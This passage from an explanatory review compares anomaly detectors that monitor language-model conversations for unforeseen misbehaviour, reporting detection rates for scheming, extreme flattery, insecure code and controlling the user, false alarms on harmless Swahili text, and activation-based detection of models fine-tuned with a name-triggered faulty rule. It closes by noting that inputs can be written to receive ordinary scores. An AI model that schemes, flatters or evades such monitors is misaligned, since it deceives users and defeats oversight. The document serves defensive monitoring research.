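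| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. The detection rates for the seven unforeseen kinds alone average 31.3%, 36.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. The detectors help, but even the best combination misses about three in five unsafe conversations of these kinds.

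Feng and colleagues conclude that averaging over the whole conversation dilutes the signal when only a few tokens are unusual, which explains part of the failure on tools. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks for a pizza, but the only tool available calculates mortgage payments. The assistant calls it anyway, with a loan of 50,000. Very few tokens in this conversation are surprising, whereas a flattering reply contains surprising words throughout. Feng and colleagues didn't test a windowed score, which might have done better.

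Adding perplexity also made the results on tools slightly worse than with the classifier alone. This may be because tool calls and code follow rigid formats, so most of their tokens are easy to predict. Since the combined score is a sum, a low perplexity can partly offset a high score from the classifier. If so, the cause is similar to that of the failure on house numbers, where simple images received low surprisals. Kim and Jeong guard against this by flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones.

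Perplexity raised the published average by between 0.2 and 5.4 percentage points across three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5. The gain was smallest for the largest Gemma model, which Feng and colleagues suspect they didn't train well. With both detectors, the smallest Qwen classifier scored 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% scored by a Qwen classifier about 20 times larger without them.

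As an alternative, Feng and colleagues trained the classifier on more kinds of misbehaviour, adding six of the seven unforeseen kinds to the training set and testing on the seventh. For Gemma 2 9B, detection of scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but detection of insecure code reached only 1.9%.

### Harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language

An unfamiliar conversation can be harmless. To measure how often this causes alarms, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili by machine and kept the same thresholds:

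| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector correctly identified the Swahili conversations as unlike anything in its training data, but the operator wants to know whether conversations are harmful. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to inputs from the reference distribution, so it doesn't cover these conversations. If 2% of harmless conversations were in Swahili, the detector would flag about 3% of all harmless conversations, three times the intended rate.

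Adding just 20 examples to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector removed most of these alarms without reducing its average detection rate, though the remaining alarm rate, 7.6%, is still well above 1%. This fix works only after someone has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless. The same problem could arise with any other language, file format or hobby missing from the training data.

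*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Its detector learns from safe English text only and flags prompts that are far from that text, as measured with three text-embedding models. The detector's performance varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages. But each test compared harmful text from a benchmark with safe text from the researchers' own collection, so a detector that flagged every foreign sentence would also have done well. The Swahili test is stricter because the unfamiliar conversations were harmless. *Trust The Typical* does report 75% fewer wrongly refused prompts on a separate benchmark, OR-Bench, so its detector doesn't simply flag every change of style.

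Harmless changes in wording can make English text unfamiliar too. Haller and colleagues used typos, unusual word order and translation to raise the perplexity of factual statements without changing their meaning. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activations. In every model family and dataset the researchers tested, the probes became less accurate as perplexity rose. High perplexity is a reason to trust a model's output less, even when nobody intends harm.

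### Which texts perplexity can detect

Perplexity also detects some kinds of unfamiliar text far better than others. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested it with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a large mixed collection of text called the Pile. The table gives AUROCs for perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance and their own method, AP-OOD:

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
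|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Posts from 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Articles on long Covid | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |

Perplexity is almost perfect on Twitter posts but no better than guessing on annual reports. It beats the Mahalanobis distance on four of the five datasets here, but in MOOD the Mahalanobis distance added slightly more on average, so neither is better in general.

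AP-OOD is designed to avoid a second kind of dilution, which occurs when a detector averages the internal vectors of a text's tokens. Suppose familiar texts have two tokens, one near the point (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't separate them. AP-OOD instead learns several weighted averages, each emphasising different tokens.

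AP-OOD has the highest average AUROC, but at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar texts, it missed 88% of the 4chan posts, while perplexity missed 73%. Hofmann and colleagues also used a separate collection of unfamiliar text to choose AP-OOD's settings, even for the version that doesn't train on such text.

How well perplexity works also depends on the task. Hofmann and colleagues found that the perplexity of a model's own output had an average AUROC of 0.72 for translation and 0.64 for summarisation. They attribute the difference to how many acceptable answers each task has. High surprisal in a translation suggests that the model is performing poorly, because a sentence has only a few good translations, but an article has so many good summaries that even a good one can be surprising.

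### Detectors that read internal activations

Some misbehaviour is barely detectable from the prompt. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The same sum would get a right or a wrong answer depending on who was supposedly asking. The surprisal of the prompt would be of little use here, so they looked for unusual patterns in the models' internal activations.

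The detectors were trained on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested on hard questions with new names from both groups. On five arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC for Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97, and the best detector reached 1.000 on every task. On five other tasks, the average was between 0.42 and 0.53.

On some of the other tasks, Llama had never properly learned to use the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for questions about city populations, but the average AUROC there was still only 0.49, compared with 0.91 for Mistral. No detector worked on all models and tasks. Surprisal did badly, with an average AUROC of 0.58 for Llama when a normalizing flow estimated the density of the activations. The Mahalanobis distance, applied to the output of the same flow, reached 0.74.

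More recently, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to describe the activations. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. In several of their models, only about 100 of 16,384 features were active at once. Their simpler method groups safe texts into clusters, keeps the features that are most often active, and scores a new text by its distance from the nearest cluster centre.

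They fitted this detector to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models and tested it on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. On the five larger models, its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.94, while a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The gap was much larger at a practical false-alarm rate of 5%, where the detector caught between 26% and 68% of the unsafe texts and the classifier caught between 91% and 96%. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to the original activations had almost the same average AUROC as the detector (0.903 and 0.904), so the sparse features added little to overall accuracy in this test.

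When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text, the problem seen with Swahili returned. The AUROC was between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models, and on three of them the harmless texts usually scored as more anomalous than the unsafe ones. The unsafe texts and the new harmless texts tended to fall into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of each group of texts. The AUROC then rose to between 0.962 and 0.986.

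Many operators can probably make this correction, but it requires labeled examples of harm, and the main attraction of the approach is that it needs none. The detector uses the labels to learn which unfamiliar texts are harmful, which it can't learn from safe data alone.

### What share of the alarms matter

As with any detector, most alarms can be false when harmful conversations are rare. If a share π of conversations is harmful, the detection rate is R and the false-alarm rate is α, the share of alarms that point to real harm is

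πR / (πR + (1 − π)α).

The MOOD monitor with both detectors catches 39.2% of unforeseen misbehaviour at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 involves such misbehaviour, then out of a million conversations the monitor correctly flags 392 of the 1,000 harmful ones. It also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only 3.8% of its alarms are correct. With the classifier alone, 3.0% are correct. If 2% of the harmless conversations are in Swahili, the monitor with both detectors raises about 29,300 false alarms, and the share of correct alarms falls to 1.3%.

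An alarm can still be useful. Without the Swahili conversations, an alarm raises the chance that a conversation is harmful from one in 1,000 to about one in 26. That may justify a slower and more expensive check, but it would be a poor reason to block a user automatically.

Half of the alarms would matter only if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.039% with no loss of detection, which is unlikely. An operator also couldn't set a threshold for that rate by counting MOOD's 2,160 familiar conversations, because the smallest rarity they can give is 0.046%.

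Detectors can look much better in published results than they would in real use, because test sets often contain a far larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does. Kim and Jeong report that 97.9% of their alarms were for real attacks, at a false-alarm rate of 0.81%. Judging by their published rates, about 27% of the test cases were attacks. If only one in 1,000 had been, about 11% of the same detector's alarms would have been for real attacks.

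Their false-alarm rate was also higher than the calibration suggested. They set the threshold at the 99.94th percentile of scores for harmless traffic, which should have given a rate of 0.06%, but the rate in the test was about 13 times that. Two video streams caused most of the false alarms. Detection rates may be lower outside the laboratory too, since people who know how a monitor computes its score can write harmful inputs that receive ordinary scores.
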